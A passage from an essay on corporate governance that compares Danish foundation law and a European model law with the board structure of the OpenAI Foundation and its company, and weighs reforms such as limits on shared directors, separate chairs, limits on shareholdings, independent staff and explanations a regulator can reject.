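| How many must be independent? | At least a third under the code | At least two, or one on a board of three |
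| May the company's managing director join the foundation's board? | Yes, but not as chair or deputy chair without permission | No |
| May one person chair both boards? | Yes | Yes |
| May a foundation director receive a bonus from the company? | The code advises against it | No |

The model law's limit is harder for a sitting board to remove than for a founder. A founder can write an exception into the charter from the start, but a board that wanted one later would have to change the charter, which requires a public authority's approval.

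If the model law applied to OpenAI, Altman would have to leave the Foundation's board or give up his executive post. The two boards would also share too many directors unless the Foundation's charter allowed it. Kolter and Christiano would probably meet the minimum of two independent directors, the same number of separate directors that the attorneys general required. Taylor could still chair both boards.

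In its comments, the European Law Institute describes some overlap between the boards as a useful way to bring knowledge of the business and its values to the foundation, as long as independent directors balance the insiders.

The model law's rule on conflicts of interest is also broader than Denmark's, which covers only agreements and lawsuits. Under the model law, foundation directors may not take part in any decision in which they have a personal economic interest. A shared director who receives a large fee from the company would arguably have to abstain when the foundation decides whether to reappoint them to the company's board.

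The supervising authority would still have little say over how a foundation uses its votes. Under the model law, it can review a business judgement only if the board clearly had too little information or acted on improper considerations. Protecting colleagues on the company's board might count as improper, but an authority would find it hard to prove that this was the motive. A decision to release an AI model might well also count as a business judgement, so a country that wanted to use the model law for AI companies would need to specify who reviews safety decisions.

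### A limit on shared directors

If an American regulator adopted the Danish limit, the Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board could outvote those who do and replace that board. None of the other changes discussed below would give them this power.

The directors who left the company's board would gradually know less about its business. The two boards would also be more likely to disagree, and investors might pay less for shares in a company whose parent could suddenly replace its leaders. These drawbacks may be acceptable for the sake of a safety mission, since a parent that restrains the company significantly will probably worry investors at times.

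The Foundation could avoid these drawbacks by letting shared directors stay on both boards but allowing only separate directors to vote on who runs the company. But with two separate directors, this would give control of OpenAI to two people, who would deadlock whenever they disagreed. The Foundation would need perhaps five separate directors for this to be sensible, so it would still have to recruit.

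If the Foundation's present majority picked the new separate directors, it could choose people who were unlikely to oppose it. Letting the existing separate directors nominate the new ones would reduce that risk.

### Different chairs

A ban on chairing both boards would address the chair's extra influence, which the Novo Nordisk case showed the Danish limit does not address. With a separate chair, the Foundation could put any failings of the company's board on its agenda even if the company's chair preferred not to discuss them.

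Banning one person from chairing both boards would require little change, since Taylor could give up one of his chairs and stay on both boards as an ordinary director. The two chairs might send the company's executives conflicting messages, but the boards could agree in advance on which questions the parent decides. The larger drawback is that shared directors would still have most of the votes on the separate chair's board, so the ban would work best together with the numerical limit.

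### Limits on shareholdings

A director with $20 million of company shares would lose $1 million if a safety delay lowered the share price by 5%. A limit on shareholdings would reduce the temptation to oppose such delays for every director of the parent, including those who are not on the company's board. It would also implement part of Eldar and Ørberg's proposal on investors.

The limit would make recruitment harder, because technology companies often pay directors partly in shares and many AI researchers own shares in the companies where they have worked. The parent could pay a higher fixed fee instead of shares and give new directors time to sell any they already own. Small holdings through a diversified fund could be exempt, since they would hardly affect anyone's judgement.

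It would be better for OpenAI to settle this before its own IPO, which Not For Private Gain says it reportedly plans for 2027 or earlier. Once the shares trade every day, directors will be able to see how each safety decision affects their wealth.

Directors with ties to customers or suppliers need a different rule. Banning them all would exclude many people who understand the industry, and a bank that uses ChatGPT is not in the same position as a large shareholder. Most of these directors would need only to publish the tie and stay out of decisions that affect their own business.

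### Staff and advisers for the parent

Separate directors can stop a dangerous release only if they learn about it in time. The members of OpenAI's safety committee serve part-time, and the Foundation's known hires as of September 2026 were for grants and general operations.

The Foundation could afford its own specialists. One per cent of its planned $1 billion in yearly spending would be $10 million, enough for 20 people at $500,000 each. They could read test results before the results reached the committee, question the company's engineers and investigate incidents. The Foundation could also hire its own lawyers to advise on when shared directors should abstain.

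The company has to lend staff to the Foundation for free, but these staff may hesitate to criticise managers who will later decide on their promotions. The Foundation should hire at least the senior people itself and guarantee that they will not return to the company soon after their work at the Foundation ends.

The main drawbacks would be weaker security, because more people would have access to unreleased models and confidential plans, and delay, because the company's engineers would have to spend time answering the staff's questions. The staff would also need a right to see the company's systems, or they would depend on what the company chose to send them. A small foundation with a simple business could reasonably consider this excessive. But for a parent that may have to judge within days whether a model is dangerous, having such staff is probably the most useful of these changes after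 the numerical limit.

### Explanations that a regulator can reject

If OpenAI kept its present boards, a rule like Denmark's could at least require it to explain each year why the Foundation shares so many directors with the company and what protects the mission instead. This would address a gap in the attorneys general's conditions, which set a fixed minimum that a company can meet once and then never discuss again.

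A regulator of AI companies would need the power to reject an explanation that named no real safeguard, to avoid the Danish problem of poor reasons being repeated for years. For example, it could accept "only separate directors vote on the company's board, and they have their own staff" and reject "our directors understand both roles". After a rejection, the parent would have a fixed period, perhaps a year, to change its board or propose a safeguard that the regulator accepted.

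The regulator would then be judging how a private organisation governs itself, which the Danish Foundation Authority mostly avoids. The regulator could make mistakes, and a politician in charge of it could use the power to punish a company for unrelated reasons. A right of appeal to a court would reduce this risk but slow the process. Some explanations would also have to stay partly secret, because a full account of how a company controls dangerous models could help attackers.

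Eldar and Ørberg suggest a stronger sanction, in which an authority could remove a nonprofit's board, subject to court review, if the board consistently refused to use its votes to make the company respect the mission. This would give shared directors a reason to take their duties to the nonprofit seriously, but removing a board is too drastic for an ordinary disagreement about a release date.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein propose that governments appoint one or a few directors or observers at AI companies. An observer could check whether the safeguards in a published explanation were in use. They also warn that an unusual governance structure may reassure regulators into supervising the company less. If California relaxed its other checks on OpenAI because the Foundation had reached the Danish limit, the public could be less protected than before.
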